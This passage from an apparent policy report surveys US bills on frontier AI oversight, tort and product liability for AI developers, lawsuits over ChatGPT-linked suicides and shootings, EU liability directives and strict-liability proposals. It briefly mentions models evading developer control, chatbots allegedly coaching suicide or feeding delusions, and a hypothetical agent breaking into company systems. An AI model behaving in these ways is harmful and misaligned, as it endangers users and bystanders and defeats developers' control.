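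The larger difference is who can stop a model. Under Anthropic's draft, only the Commerce Department could have a model suspended, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control, so a chemical weapon would not be enough. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. It is clearly weaker on emergency powers, because a Secretary can act within hours, while a judge has to hear a case first. But requiring a judge protects better against political misuse. Anthropic has reason to care about that, since the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026. The FRONTIER Act guards against political misuse by making the Secretary's emergency order the only way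 anyone in the federal government, including the President, can restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk.

Senator Warner's Secure AI Act would assign testing to the National Security Agency (NSA). Developers would have to give the agency a working copy of each covered model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. King & Spalding point out that the NSA could offer guidance but not block the release or require changes, and that the bill does not say what happens if testing takes longer than 21 days. A developer that refused access would pay at least $100,000 for each day the model stayed on the market without the NSA's guidance. The bill covers models based on their capabilities, regardless of training compute, and a risk board based at NIST would design the tests that determine which models qualify. The NSA knows far more about cyberattacks than a private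 verifier could, and developers do not fund it. But because the duty arises only when a model goes on the market, a developer could apparently use a dangerous model internally for years without showing it to the agency.

Executive Order 14409, which the White House issued in June 2026, creates a voluntary version of this. Developers may submit models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release, but face no consequences if they do not.

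Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body funded by the industry. King & Spalding report that leading AI companies have suggested modelling such a body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has discussed the idea with them. FINRA is a private organisation, funded by fees from American stockbrokers, that writes rules for them, inspects them and fines them. It works because a federal agency supervises it and because most brokers must belong to it to deal lawfully with the public. An AI body could pool the industry's money and hire experts at industry salaries, so that a verifier would no longer depend on one client. Unless the law made membership compulsory, however, a developer could respond to an unwelcome ruling by leaving.

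The White House has meanwhile secured a promise of outside auditors without legislation. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors.

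| Scheme | Who judges | Who could stop a model | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Licensed verifiers that the developer hires | Secretary of Commerce, by emergency order | House bill |
| Draft AEGIS Act | Registered evaluators that the developer may pay | A federal judge, at the Commerce Department's request | Private draft |
| Secure AI Act | NSA | Nobody | Senate bill |
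| Executive Order 14409 | Government testers, if the developer volunteers | Nobody | In force |
| Industry standards body | Experts whom the industry funds | Nobody, unless a law made membership compulsory | Proposal |
| White House accord | Outside auditors that the company hires | Nobody | Voluntary; auditors due by 31 December |

None of the bills would combine the NSA's expertise with the verifiers' access, though the two would complement each other. A verifier could spend months studying how a company makes decisions, which the NSA would not do, and the NSA could run attacks that few private firms know how to design.

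### The bill's prospects

The FRONTIER Act does not appear to have had a hearing. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending in committee, with a second referral to the Science Committee. In August Representative Suhas Subramanyam pressed for a September markup, where the committee would amend the bill and vote on it. Kelley (2026) reported in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* that Subramanyam also wanted new language on containing models, after an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The November hearing Obernolte hoped for does not seem to have taken place either.

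The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its supporters will have to introduce it again. By November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Trahan published a summary of a revised version on 19 November. As Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) explains, the revision would let stricter state laws survive, but she has not released the full text. It would also require developers to disclose, and auditors to examine, the use of AI systems to build their successors. METR's work at Anthropic gives some idea of what such an audit could find.

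Trahan's party will control both chambers, and Lau and colleagues put its majorities at no less than 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. It could hold hearings and pass a bill through the House without Republican votes. The Senate usually needs 60 votes to end debate, so at least four Republicans would have to agree. President Trump could still veto the bill, and overriding him would take about 30 more votes in the House and 11 more in the Senate. Losing Obernolte would therefore hurt the bill's chances, since Trahan could pass it through the House without him but would need Republicans like him to make it law.

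Representative Ted Lieu plans to push an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require companies to maintain the technical means to shut their systems down and let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents. Scott Wiener, who wrote several of California's AI laws and enters the House in January, wants independently verified safety standards, with fines for companies that violate them. Such fines would fill the largest gap in the FRONTIER Act, which allows a developer that receives a bad opinion to continue as before if it files the opinion on time.

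## How existing law assigns liability to AI developers

Anyone harmed with the help of an AI model can already sue the developer under ordinary negligence and product liability law. In the United States this is mostly state law, which judges have built up case by case. By December 2026 dozens of victims and relatives, nine American states and the government of British Columbia had sued OpenAI over ChatGPT. None of those suits appears to have reached a jury, so nobody yet knows how well the existing rules work for AI.

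### One claim from start to finish

Suppose a criminal asks a chatbot for help with ransomware, software that locks files until the victim pays, and then uses the ransomware on a hospital. The hospital's computers fail for two days, surgeons postpone an operation, and a patient called Ana loses her leg. The criminal is abroad and out of reach, so Ana sues the chatbot's developer for $3 million. To win in negligence, she must prove that the developer owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty, that the breach caused her injury, and that the law compensates that kind of injury.

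Ana has a good argument that the developer owed her a duty of care. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) explains that a company must take reasonable care not to injure anyone whom its activities foreseeably put at risk. Ana never used the chatbot, so she never agreed to terms of service that might limit her rights. The developer will reply that American law seldom requires anyone to control a stranger or warn of his plans unless there is a special relationship. In *Tarasoff* (1976), for example, California's Supreme Court held that psychotherapists must take reasonable care to protect a person whom a patient seriously threatens. Ana can answer that the developer's own product helped to write the ransomware, so her complaint is not that the developer failed to rescue her.

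Breach is harder to prove, because Ana has to name a precaution that the developer should have taken and didn't. Many courts use a test that Judge Learned Hand set out in 1947, under which a company is careless if it omits a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Suppose hackers do $50 million of harm each year with the model's help, and a better filter would prevent $10 million of it for $4 million a year. Leaving out the filter would be negligent. But Ana knows none of those figures, and the developer may never have worked them out. Her lawyers can usually get the developer's internal documents only if the case survives a motion to dismiss, in which the developer argues that the claim would fail even if all her allegations were true.

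Industry practice could help Ana, since courts treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of negligence. However, only a handful of frontier developers exist and their methods change every few months, so courts have little settled practice to compare against. Certification would establish some. If the developer had ignored a verifier's warning, that warning would be about the best evidence Ana could have. A favourable report would help the developer but would not decide the case, because courts typically treat compliance with regulations as necessary but not sufficient to avoid liability.

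Next, Ana must trace the attack to the model. The criminal may have used several models, or an open one on his own computer that left no record with anybody. Even if she finds the conversation, she has to show that the attack would probably have failed if the developer had installed the filter. Suppose the criminal's chance of success was 60 per cent with the model's help and 40 per cent without it. Out of every 60 attacks that succeed with the model's help, 40 would have succeeded anyway, so the chance that the attack on Ana succeeded because of that help is one in three. She needs more than one in two, so the help must have more than doubled his chance of success.

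This rule can be very lenient on developers. If 1,000 criminals got the same help, there would be 200 extra successful attacks, yet every victim would face the same one-in-three odds and might lose. Rival models make the problem worse, because each developer can argue that if its chatbot had refused, the criminal could have got help from another careless developer's. In practice, a jury would look at the particular conversation as well as the averages. A log showing that the criminal had been stuck for weeks until the model repaired his code would be far more persuasive than statistics.

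The developer's last argument on causation is that the criminal's own choice broke the chain between its carelessness and Ana's injury. Courts now mostly ask whether the misuse was foreseeable. Van der Merwe and colleagues think it often will be, because AI companies have themselves warned of serious misuse. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, also supports Ana, because it says a crime does not excuse a defendant whose conduct was careless because it made that crime likely. But van der Merwe and colleagues point out that some courts have rejected claims against gun makers even when the shootings were foreseeable, partly because they thought such liability would be bad for society. State courts could disagree about AI in the same way.

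Damages for a lost leg are straightforward. The hospital would have more trouble recovering its lost income, because many states restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss. A large cyberattack could cause billions of dollars of such losses. Ana might not collect the full $3 million either. A jury could divide the blame among the criminal, the developer and the hospital, which kept no backups, and in some states each defendant pays only its own share. A developer that was 10 per cent to blame would then owe her $300,000.

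### Whether a model is a product

Product liability would let Ana focus on the model instead of the developer's conduct. In most states, bystanders as well as buyers can sue the manufacturer of a defective product. But the law developed around physical goods, and courts have usually declined to treat software as a product unless it was built into a physical one. OpenAI has described ChatGPT in court as a "software based service", according to the National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026).

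OpenAI has a respectable argument that a chatbot's advice is not a product. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom hunters needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, and a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. A chatbot that gives bad advice looks rather like the encyclopedia. But an author does not adjust a book to keep each reader reading, while a developer designs how its model responds to millions of people and can change that design overnight. The case for calling a model a product is therefore stronger when the complaint is about how it behaves with users than when it is about a single wrong fact.

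If the model is a product, Ana must show a defect. Courts use two main tests for a defective design. Under the first, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, which is hard to apply to a technology whose users have few fixed expectations. Under the second, courts weigh the design's risks against its benefits, and many states require the claimant to show that a reasonable alternative design existed. In California, by contrast, once the claimant shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer has to prove that the benefits outweighed the risks. That would help Ana a great deal, since the developer has nearly all the evidence.

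An alternative design for a model might be different training, an added filter or a rule that ends certain conversations. The parents of Bowen Wan, an engineer with epilepsy, allege that ChatGPT planned her withdrawal from her medication over about 25 days, after which she died. As an alternative design, they argue that OpenAI could have made its guidance on medical advice as firm as its ban on reproducing copyrighted text, which the company's Model Spec treated as a rule no user could override, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication*. This argument proves only that a firm rule was possible. A jury would still have to consider the people who benefit from asking about their medicines, just as in Ana's case it would have to consider the security engineers whom a stricter filter would obstruct.

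Software has one advantage as evidence over a car crash, which engineers can't repeat with the same driver. They could feed the same conversation to the original model and a safer version a thousand times each and count the harmful answers. This requires the developer to keep the old model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o, the model in many of these suits, from its consumer app in February 2026, so claimants need courts to ensure that the company keeps a copy.

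Failure to warn is a separate kind of defect. A claim based on it suits a user who did not know about a danger, or a parent who would have acted on a warning. It would do little to help Ana, because she never saw the chatbot and the criminal would have ignored any warning.

### The American cases

The best-known ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, killed himself in February 2024 after months of talking to a chatbot that imitated a character from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the chatbot's maker, its founders and Google. In May 2025 a federal judge, Anne Conway, allowed most of the claims to proceed, including claims that Google was liable as the supplier of a component.

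Conway treated the chatbot app as a product so far as the claims concerned its design, but not so far as they concerned ideas expressed in the conversations. Lawyers disagree about what she decided. The National Law Review reports that she found the chatbot to be a product, while Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* reports that she left the question open, and each is partly right. She assumed that the claimant's allegations were true, as judges do at that stage of a case. Her ruling binds no other judge, and no court tested the allegations because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

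*Raine v. OpenAI* concerns Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who killed himself in April 2025. His parents say that he mentioned suicide to ChatGPT at least 250 times over seven months and that the chatbot coached him on methods, CBS News reported in *California family pushes for AI chatbot protections after son's death*. Their *First Amended Complaint* claims strict product liability and negligence, each for defective design and failure to warn.

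OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Adam's death. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company blamed his misuse of the product and cited terms of service that forbid asking for advice about suicide. OpenAI also said that he had thought about suicide since he was 11 and had increased his dose of a medication that made him worse. The terms of service are a weak defence if the company could foresee that distressed teenagers would ignore them. The argument that there were other causes is a more serious defence, because a jury would have to decide whether Adam would have lived if ChatGPT had behaved differently.

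In February 2026 a California court grouped *Raine* with eleven other suits so that one judge can deal with the questions they share, without deciding whether any of them has merit. In four of the cases, the families also rely on negligence per se, a rule that treats breaking a safety law as proof of carelessness, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). That law is California's ban on deliberately aiding or encouraging suicide, which may be hard to apply to software because the families would have to show deliberate encouragement. The group has kept growing, and the Raines were still in litigation in August.

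#### When the user harms somebody else

Several suits resemble Ana's more closely. In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, after ChatGPT allegedly supported his belief that she was spying on him. Her estate sued OpenAI in state court, and his sued in federal court. In April 2026 Judge Richard Seeborg let the federal case continue, reasoning that whether the chatbot's design caused her death is a separate question from whether it caused his, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can't pull plug on family's suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Adams's estate has one advantage over Ana because it can argue that the chatbot helped create the wish to kill, whereas the hacker in Ana's case already wanted to attack somebody.

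A gunman killed two people and wounded six at Florida State University in April 2025. Prosecutors say ChatGPT had advised him on weapons and on when and where to attack (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI replied that ChatGPT had given factual answers available across the internet. This repeats the argument about rival sources, that the chatbot made little difference if the gunman could easily have found the same facts elsewhere. The company also told the court that chatbots are not liable for the criminal use of facts and that ChatGPT is not a product (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*). After the victims amended their claims, OpenAI filed a new motion to dismiss in late November (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

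The lawsuits over the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, depend on what OpenAI knew about the shooter. In February 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed eight people there, six of them children. OpenAI's automated system had flagged her account for violent content the previous June. The company closed the account but did not tell the police, and she opened another. The families say that OpenAI's safety team had wanted to alert the authorities. Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised in April for the failure to alert them, according to NPR's *Families sue OpenAI over Canadian mass shooter's use of ChatGPT* (2026). Thirty more people who had been at the school sued in September, alleging that public relations officials had overruled the safety team, which OpenAI denies, as NPR reported in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

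OpenAI can hardly claim it had no warning, but it argues that it should not have to meet the standard that applies to psychotherapists (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). A therapist knows one patient well, while OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, many of whom write violent fiction. That is a good reason not to make OpenAI report every threat, but a weaker reason not to make it report conversations its own staff had read. The families must still prove that a call to the police in June would have prevented the shooting the following February. They also argue that ChatGPT itself encouraged the shooter's violent thoughts, a claim that does not depend on any duty to warn.

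OpenAI wants these cases heard in British Columbia. The province, which is also suing, objects that the chat logs and the company's internal records are in the United States (Capriel, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*, 2026). On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley ordered the logs released with narrow redactions (CityNews, *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations*, 2026). The logs are due to become public on 8 December.

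In a similar case, a woman suing OpenAI anonymously alleges that its system closed her former boyfriend's account for activity involving "Mass Casualty Weapons", that an employee restored it the next day, and that the company later did nothing about her report that he was stalking her, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Lawsuit Against OpenAI for Allegedly Fueling User's Delusions* (2026). A judge ordered OpenAI to keep the account blocked for several weeks while the court considered a longer order. A court can therefore sometimes act before further harm occurs, if the person at risk knows who poses the threat.

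These cases give a developer an incentive not to monitor its users, because monitoring produces evidence that the developer knew about the danger, and without that evidence it can plead ignorance. Courts can correct this by treating the failure to monitor as a breach in itself, and California's rule on design defects would have much the same effect.

#### Speech, safety claims and the undecided questions

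OpenAI has also invoked the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway was not prepared to hold at that stage that a chatbot's output is protected speech. AI companies may also rely on Section 230, a 1996 law that shields online services from liability for content that other people provide. Section 230 fits chatbots poorly because the model generates the answer.

Claimants try to avoid both defences by attacking a product's design instead of its content. A California jury found Meta and YouTube liable on this basis for harm to a young user. In June 2026 the trial judge upheld the verdict, finding substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed her regardless of the content she saw, according to Mondaq's *What The Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow For AI Tort Litigation*. Meta expects to win on appeal. Design is harder to separate from content in a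 chatbot, because a model's tendency to agree with its users exists only in the words it produces, whereas endless scrolling is separate from the videos a user sees.

The nine states suing OpenAI have an easier route than private plaintiffs. Florida sued in June, and the other eight sued on 14 October. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the eight mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were not. A state can generally win a deception case without tracing a particular injury to a particular answer. Iowa's additional claim, over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents, comes closer than any of the private suits to the dangers that frontier safety laws address.

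No appellate court seems to have decided whether a general-purpose model is a product, whether Section 230 or the First Amendment protects its answers, or when a user's crime relieves the developer of liability. No trial has established how much testing a reasonable frontier developer would do. It is just as unclear whether a developer must pay for harm done with stolen weights, or whether an operator that only rents out chips owes the victims anything, and both questions matter a great deal for data centres. Answers will come slowly, because suits take years and most settle, as *Garcia* did.

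### The European directives

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, defines software as a product, whether the customer installs it or uses it over the internet. Its recitals, which explain the law's purpose, specifically mention AI systems. The directive replaces a 1985 law and covers products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. A model already on sale before that date stays under the old law unless the developer substantially modifies it later. Free and open-source software is exempt unless someone supplies it commercially.

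A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A manufacturer can be liable for a defect however careful it was, unless it proves that the scientific knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. That defence could matter for a frontier model with an ability nobody had predicted.

The rules on evidence would help Ana more than anything in American negligence law. Once a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence, subject to protection for trade secrets. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. It also presumes a defect if the product violated a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult,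 the court can presume a defect or a causal link that the claimant has shown to be likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

Under the directive, a manufacturer's liability is not reduced because a third party's act contributed to the damage. If Ana sued under it, the court would not cut her award to a tenth because of the hacker, but she would still have to show that a defect in the model was one of the causes.

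Information is a difficulty in Europe as well, because the directive's recitals exclude it from the definition of a product. In *VI v Krone* (2021), decided under the old law, a reader suffered a skin reaction after following a newspaper column that said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. The EU's Court of Justice held that the bad advice did not make the newspaper defective. A developer might likewise argue that a bad answer does not make a chatbot defective. A claimant could reply that an AI system is software, which the directive expressly covers, and that its function is to generate answers. The Court will probably have to settle this.

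Only individuals can claim under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property and loss of personal data. An organisation such as a hospital would have to claim under national negligence law. The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022, would have made such claims easier by letting courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presume that a defendant's fault had caused what the system did.

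The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it foresaw no agreement. Several governments doubted that the proposal was needed on top of the AI Act and the new product rules, and technology companies had lobbied against it. The Commission was also trying to reduce regulation to make Europe more competitive. That same week, the American vice-president, JD Vance, attacked European technology rules at a summit in Paris, but the commissioner responsible, Henna Virkkunen, denied bowing to American pressure. Axel Voss, who led work on the proposal in the European Parliament, said its withdrawal would leave legal uncertainty that benefited only the big technology companies. Claims based on fault therefore still depend on the national rules of the 27 member states.

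### Bills that would make AI a product

Three American proposals would do by statute what the EU has done. Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025 (Leake & Andersson, *Product Liability Claims Against AI Developers*). Senator Marsha Blackburn released the Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft of nearly 300 pages, in March 2026 (Stone, 2026, *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability*). The Future of Life Institute has published Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, a model bill for state legislatures.

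| | AI LEAD Act | Blackburn draft | Future of Life Institute bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level | Federal | Federal | State |
| Covers | AI systems generally | AI systems generally | Frontier models, defined by capability |
| Proving a defect | Court may infer one if such harm ordinarily results from a defect | No alternative design needed if the design is "manifestly unreasonable" | Court weighs controls, security and testing; missing records count against the developer |
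| Who else may pay | The company using the system, if it altered or misused it, or if the developer is insolvent or out of reach | The company using the system, if it contributed to the harm | Distributors and users of the model that contributed to the harm |
| State law | Displaced only where it conflicts | General common law survives; some conflicting rules do not | Adds to existing claims |

The AI LEAD Act shares the Blackburn draft's "manifestly unreasonable" test but does not define the phrase, so courts would have to decide what it means for a model. Under the Act, a developer need not warn of obvious risks, but a risk is presumed not to be obvious to a user under 18. That presumption would help the Raines. Both federal texts cover financial harm as well as physical injury, so the hospital might have a claim in addition to Ana's. Blackburn's draft would also repeal Section 230 after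 two years.

The institute's bill would do most to help Ana prove her case. Developers would have to keep records of testing, model behaviour and incidents for at least six years, and a court could infer that any missing records would have hurt the developer's case. Developers could not argue in their defence that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly. A security certificate would become evidence in a liability case, because whether the developer protected the model's weights from theft is one factor in deciding whether the model is defective. The certificate would not be a complete defence, since under the bill complying with a regulation or voluntary standard does not by itself defeat a claim.

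The bill's definition of a distributor also matters to data centre operators, because it includes a company that makes a model available to others by hosting it. A cloud provider could therefore be liable for a victim's entire loss if its own conduct was a proximate cause of the harm, meaning a cause close enough for the law to count. Renting out chips for a training run probably would not make a provider a distributor, since it would not be making the model available to anyone.

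The bill defines a frontier model broadly, as any model that can handle two kinds of mental task and could cause death or severe psychological harm if it operated without meaningful human control. Some modest chatbots might meet that test, although the bill also mentions a training threshold of 10^26 operations for identifying developers. A legislature that wants to reach only the largest companies would have to narrow the definition.

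Even if the law treated a model as a product, the hacker's crime might protect the developer from Ana's claim. Under the institute's bill, courts would consider safeguards against foreseeable misuse, which favours her. But the bill keeps the requirement of proximate cause, so a judge who thinks the crime broke the chain of causation could still rule against her.

The AI LEAD Act went to the Senate Judiciary Committee in 2025 and does not appear to have left it. Like the FRONTIER Act, it will lapse in January unless its sponsors reintroduce it. The AI LEAD Act would impose strict liability only if the model was defective. Some advocates of liability for catastrophes want developers to pay even when nobody can identify a defect.

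## Strict liability for catastrophic harm

Supporters of strict liability for catastrophes hope that it would lead developers to take precautions that a court would never think to ask about.

In the economic model of accidents, society does best when a developer minimises the cost of care plus the expected harm, x + p(x)L, where x is spending on care, p(x) is the probability of harm at that level of spending, and L is the size of the harm. The developer does this by spending on care until the next dollar reduces the expected harm by exactly a dollar.

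Suppose a precaution costs $200 million and cuts the chance of a $50 billion harm from 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent. The expected harm falls from $500 million to $250 million, so the precaution is worth its price. A strictly liable developer that could pay the damages would take the precaution, because its expected costs, including the precaution, would fall from $500 million to $450 million.

Under negligence, the developer's incentive to take a precaution depends on whether a court would notice its absence. The precaution might be a year of research into a kind of deception that nobody has yet seen in a model. After a disaster, the victims' lawyers would be unlikely to ask why the developer had skipped it. If q is the chance that a court would notice the omission, skipping the research costs the developer $500 million × q in expected damages. Doing the research saves the developer money only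 if q is above 40 per cent.

Strict liability solves that problem, but victims must still trace the harm to the developer. If they would succeed with probability r, the precaution saves a strictly liable developer $250 million × r, which covers the $200 million cost only if r is above 80 per cent. Under negligence, if the court always noticed the omission, r would need to be above only 40 per cent, because a careful developer avoids all of the liability instead of half. Negligence therefore works better when harm is hard to trace, while strict liability has the advantage when precautions are hard to see.

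### Weil's case for strict liability

Weil argues that negligence law is wrong to focus on whether a developer left out a reasonable precaution, because a model may fail in ways that "current science cannot predict or prevent", as he put it in a July 2026 manuscript. If no precaution would have worked, the developer was not negligent and the victims get nothing. Under strict liability the developer would still pay, so it would have a reason to train fewer such models or to wait until it understood them better.

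Ramakrishnan quotes and disputes this argument in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2026 article in the Yale Journal on Regulation. He illustrates the economics with a truck driver who takes a longer route to the grocery store because it is prettier. The extra miles endanger pedestrians, but few judges would let a jury call the choice negligent.

Ramakrishnan accepts the economics but thinks that negligence law can cover the release of a dangerous model. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug that it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. By the same reasoning, an AI developer could breach its duty simply by releasing a model with a large risk that nobody knows how to reduce. Ramakrishnan found no case in which an AI developer had pleaded that its model's dangerous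 behaviour was unforeseeable. In *Raine*, for example, OpenAI instead answered that it had tested GPT-4o thoroughly.

He is probably right about a single reckless release, since a jury would have little sympathy for a company that knew the risk was large. His answer is less convincing for a developer that releases ten models, each with a risk small enough for a jury to forgive. It also doesn't help with precautions that nobody outside the company can see.

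#### Punitive damages for warning shots

Weil's second proposal deals with disasters too large for any developer or insurer to pay for. He would have courts award punitive damages, on top of compensation for the victim's loss, when a smaller incident shows that the developer risked such a disaster.

Suppose a developer releases an AI agent with a one in 1,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion, most of which no court could collect. The same flaw also has a 10 per cent chance of causing a smaller incident, in which the agent breaks into a company's systems and does $100 million of damage. If the court then adds $10 billion in punitive damages, the developer's expected payment rises by 10 per cent of $10 billion, or $1 billion, which gives it the right incentive to prevent a disaster it could never pay for. In general, the punitive award should equal the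 expected uncollectable harm divided by the chance of the smaller incident.

To apply the rule, a court would have to estimate the probabilities of both small incidents and a catastrophe. Even with full access to the company, the licensed verifiers proposed in the FRONTIER Act would struggle to estimate the chance of a catastrophe. A developer could also game the rule. If it found a patch that halved the chance of small incidents without fixing the underlying flaw, its expected payment would fall to $500 million even though a catastrophe would be just as likely as before. To correct for this, the court would have to notice the change and double the award.

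American law is a further obstacle. Courts normally reserve punitive damages for malice or reckless indifference, a requirement that Weil would drop. The Supreme Court held in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few awards of ten or more times the victim's loss will satisfy the Constitution, and the award in the example is 100 times the loss. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) it added that a jury may not punish a defendant for harming people outside the case, which makes it hard to justify an award based on deaths that a future disaster might cause. A legislature could impose a fine paid to the state instead, though the Constitution also forbids excessive fines.

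### What counts as abnormally dangerous

Strict liability for dangerous activities goes back to *Rylands v Fletcher* (1868), in which an English mill owner had to pay for the damage when his reservoir burst and flooded a neighbour's coal mine, although he had not been careless himself. American courts apply a similar rule to activities such as blasting, or storing explosives in a town. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts* lists six factors that courts weigh together to decide what else qualifies.

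| Factor | How frontier AI fares |
|---|---|
| High degree of risk | Disputed, since no model has yet caused a catastrophe |
| Harm likely to be great | Strong for biological weapons and attacks on infrastructure |
| Reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk | Strong, since nobody can guarantee how a model will behave |
| Activity not in common usage | Few companies train frontier models, but a great many people use them |
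| Unsuitable location | Little bearing, since a model can do harm far from its data centre |
| Danger outweighs value to the community | Weak for most models, which have many ordinary uses |

The later *Restatement (Third)* reduces the test to two requirements. The activity must create a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care, and it must not be in common usage. A claim against a frontier developer could fail on either requirement.

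A hacker who uses a model to write ransomware is not taking reasonable care, so the risk of misuse does not satisfy the first requirement. Courts have reasoned similarly about guns. In *Burkett v. Freedom Arms* (1985), Oregon's Supreme Court held that the danger must be inherent in the activity, whereas selling a gun is dangerous because of what the buyer may do with it. A model that attacked a power grid without being instructed to would fit the rule better. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that courts typically stop applying strict liability to manufacturers once a dangerous object has left their control. A developer that publishes its model's weights could rely on this limit, but a developer that runs the model on its own servers keeps control of it.

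The common-usage test is also an obstacle to strict liability. The *Restatement (Third)* treats gas mains and electric wires as being in common usage, even where a single company runs them, because they reach most buildings. Saxena reports that an OpenAI executive said in September that more than a billion people regularly use the company's products, so a court could easily decide that ChatGPT is in common usage too.

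Judges also prefer negligence where it is adequate. In *Indiana Harbor Belt v. American Cyanamid* (1990), a federal appeals court refused to hold a shipper strictly liable for a toxic chemical that leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago, because it saw no reason why ordinary care could not prevent such leaks. Developers would argue that careful testing can likewise prevent harm from their models. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe courts as quite hesitant to extend the list of dangerous activities, and a victim who relied on that list today would probably lose. A legislature, however, can add an activity by statute.

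### The ARCH bill

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act*, or ARCH Act, is a model state bill that would declare the development, training and release of a frontier model abnormally dangerous and make the developer strictly liable for any catastrophic harm the model causes. According to the institute's July 2026 summary, *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm*, victims cannot be expected to prove carelessness or a defect when the design and safety decisions are hidden inside a few companies.

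Harm is catastrophic under the bill if it includes any of the following:

- the deaths of at least 100 people
- substantial injury or illness to at least 500 people
- significant disruption of critical infrastructure
- more than $1 billion of damage to property

These totals include all the deaths and injuries, or all the property damage, that one developer's models cause over any twelve months, even in separate incidents. Two thousand unrelated cyberattacks in a year that each did $1 million of damage would qualify. So would 100 separate suicides in a year, if a court found that a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users had caused them. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, counts only harm from a single incident.

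The running total makes the ARCH bill much broader than its name suggests, but it also makes some cases hard to prove, because victims must still show causation. If a model helped start an epidemic, one investigation might establish causation for every victim. The family of one person who died by suicide, however, would have to show that the developer's models had caused at least 99 other deaths in the same twelve months, which is harder than proving negligence in one death. Ana, the hospital patient in the ransomware example, would face the same difficulty unless the attack had disrupted critical infrastructure. The institute's product liability bill lets courts draw conclusions from missing records, but the ARCH bill does not.

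The bill applies strict liability only to companies that have done a training run of more than 10^26 operations and that control a frontier model. A frontier model is one that can handle two kinds of mental task and can cause catastrophic harm. The compute figure is in brackets so that each state can choose its own. Because the figure applies to the company's training runs, a smaller model from the same developer would also count if it was dangerous enough.

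#### Several developers, one disaster

Every frontier developer in the "chain of development" would be liable for the whole loss. Suppose one developer trains a base model, another gives it much stronger hacking skills, and the modified model does $4 billion of damage. The victims could collect all $4 billion from the first developer. If a court decided that the second developer had caused 70 per cent of the damage, the first could recover $2.8 billion from it, but would bear that share itself if the second had gone bankrupt.

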